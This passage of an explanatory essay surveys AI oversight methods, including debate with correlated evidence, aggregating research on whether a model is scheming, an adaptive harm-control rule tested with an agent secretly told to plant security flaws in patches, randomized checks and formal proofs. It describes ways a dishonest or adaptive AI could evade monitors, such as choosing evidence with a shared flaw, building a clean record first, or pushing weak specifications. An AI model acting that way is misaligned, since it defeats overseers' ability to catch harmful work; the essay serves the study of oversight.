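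Without stability, an honest prover may lose with a correct but delicate argument. A dishonest prover doesn't benefit, because the estimator can still beat a wrong argument. An honest prover can avoid this loss by supporting each claim with many separate pieces of evidence and letting a majority decide. If the errors in the evidence are independent, the majority is almost never wrong, and small changes in the probabilities hardly affect the result.

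Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that safety again depends on independence when the prover uses this voting construction, and that the protocol doesn't check for it. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out the consequence. If each piece of evidence is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 21 pieces is wrong about once in 740,000 cases. If all 21 depend on the same hidden source, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Testing the pieces one by one would not reveal the difference between these cases. Since the prover supplies the evidence, it can also choose pieces with the same hidden flaw, and that flaw may affect several parts of the argument at once.

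The essay suggests estimating the correlation from the same prover's earlier debates and distrusting the vote when the resulting Cantelli bound is too high. It also notes that a patient prover could first build up a clean record.

### Combining correlated evidence

Many safety questions can't be settled by one checkable fact. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer whose AI agents research whether its next model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The agents write many papers, and someone has to combine them into one probability that the model is scheming. That estimate can be badly overconfident even if every paper is right about its own evidence.

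Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher.

The dependence may come from agents that share training, reviewers who share biases, or papers that share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated. The dependence can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes wrong at the same time.

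They argue that existing methods for supervising AI don't handle this well. These methods split a hard question into easier ones, but most then treat combining the answers as simple. Debate, for example, usually reduces a claim to a deductive argument, in which the parts logically imply the conclusion. When the parts are uncertain and correlated, someone has to judge how they depend on one another, which may be as hard as answering the original question. This argument covers only existing methods, so it doesn't prove that a solution is impossible. It also applies less to a code change with a definite bug, where one confirmed objection is enough to show that the change is faulty.

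Combining only a few key papers would be simpler, but the developer would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a small set of new studies that captures the findings of the larger body of papers. A separate agent would test the set by using it to predict the original papers' conclusions. A set that passes this test could still repeat an error that all the original papers share.

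### Controlling the long-run rate of harm

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that adjusts the panel's influence according to the harm that actually occurs, without trying to work out how the verifiers' errors are related.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One option is a fallback known to be harmless, such as doing nothing. Each overseer also scores every action, and the system adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for the fallback. With Δ for this total, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

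U − λΔ

where λ sets the level of caution. After the action, someone reports the harm ℓ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η is the size of the adjustment. Caution increases after harm and decreases slowly while no harm occurs.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. Over T steps, the total harm equals αT plus the overall change in λ divided by η. At some level λ̄, caution is so high that the system always chooses the fallback. The fallback causes no harm, so λ can't rise above λ̄ by more than one adjustment. Therefore

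average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting level, no higher than λ̄ + η. If λ̄ is 1 above the start and η is 0.1, the extra term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 after 1,000.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses, and for any correlation between the overseers. But it limits only the long-run average of reported harm, not the panel's miss rate or the chance that a particular action is harmful. A 5% target permits about 50 fully harmful actions in 1,000, and they may all come close together. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, since it becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred.

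The feedback also has to be accurate. Random errors average out, and a delay only lengthens the initial period. But if a panel with a blind spot supplies the harm reports, the system controls only the harm that the panel notices.

The penalty counts any difference from the fallback of doing nothing, so even an action that every overseer praises can be penalized. A blind spot among the overseers is dangerous when it leads them to score a harmful action almost the same as doing nothing. Halving that difference in scores can double λ̄, and with it the caution needed. If the difference is zero, the guarantee no longer applies.

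Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems. For each, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In half the cases, they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches, and the least thorough patch served as the fallback.

| Method | Patches with the planted flaw | Problems solved |
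|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates were close to the targets, as the theorem predicts. The overseers seem to have contributed little. An operator who knew the 55% rate could solve about 13.5% of problems, at the same 5.0% rate of flaws, by choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the fallback. The method's advantage is that it does not require that rate and adapts when conditions change. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of accepted flaws stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target, while the rate under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well over it.

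### Checks with a known chance of failure

For some tasks, a verifier can use its own random choices to limit how often a false claim passes. Suppose an agent claims that a large table of numbers, C, is the product of two others, A and B. The verifier picks a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same list. This is much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, it passes at most half the time, and it passes twenty checks with a new random list each time at most about once in a million.

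Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a general version of this result for a person who questions a language model. The assumption is that each check passes a false claim with probability at most s, whatever has happened before. Then

Pr(a false claim passes k checks) ≤ sᵏ

This is the same product rule that holds for independent verifiers, but it also holds against an agent that adapts every answer to the questions so far. An ordinary panel doesn't meet the assumption. In the blind-spot example, a verifier misses 20% of bad outputs on average, but it misses 99% of the bad outputs that the other four all missed.

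The random choice works only if the agent can't predict it, and only for tasks with a suitable test. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model could serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim were limited whatever strategy the agent used. Nobody has shown this for the models in the panels described here. Even a person who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time would complete five checks without a mistake about 90% of the time, and 20 checks only about 67% of the time.

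### Machine-checked proof

With a machine-checked proof, a false formal claim cannot pass if the checker works correctly. People first write a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. An AI agent then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small proof checker tests every step. The guarantee holds even if the agent is dishonest, knows exactly how the checker works and tries a million times, because only a valid proof passes.

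The main drawback of formal verification used to be the labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Labour is less of an obstacle now that AI agents can write very long formal proofs, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A proof can still be narrow. Suppose it shows that a program can't crash with a memory error, provided the program runs as a single thread and its input stays below a set size. The proof covers every input within those limits, which no amount of testing could do, but nothing outside them. A program without memory errors can also give wrong answers or do something its users never wanted.

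Assurance therefore depends on the checker, the specification and the assumptions about the machine that runs the code. The checker is small enough for experts to examine, and many people can use the same one. The specification is new for each task and may not match what people intended. An adaptive agent can exploit any mismatch, particularly if it helps write the specification, because a weak statement is usually easier to prove than the intended one.

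Reviewing a specification is often much less work than reviewing the code or the proof, but it takes the same kind of judgement. If a panel of AI verifiers does the reviewing, the errors they share matter again. Much of what agents produce, such as research summaries or advice to customers, also has no formal specification.

### The alternatives compared

| Approach | Assumption | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
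|---|---|---|---|
| Fault counting | At most f of 2f + 1 verifiers are wrong on any output | Each output for which this is true | Enough verifiers with separate causes of failure |
| Checkable objections | Some verifier finds the error, and the check confirms it | Errors that a verifier can point to | A check of every objection |
| Peer oversight | Some honest agent can prevent the harm and recognises it | Harmful endings in a known decision graph | Dividing control so that several agents can each prevent harm |
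| Prover-estimator debate | Stable arguments, answerable subclaims and correct human judgements | Average accuracy once training reaches equilibrium | Training two models, with few subclaims per round |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight | Accurate reports of harm, a harmless fallback and overseers that can tell other actions from it | Long-run average of reported harm | Harm while the system adjusts, and less useful work |
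| Random checks | Each check has a known limit on passing false claims | Each claim, even from an adaptive agent | Finding a suitable test and carrying it out correctly |
| Machine-checked proof | The checker, specification and machine model are right | Every case within the specification | Writing the proof and reviewing the specification |
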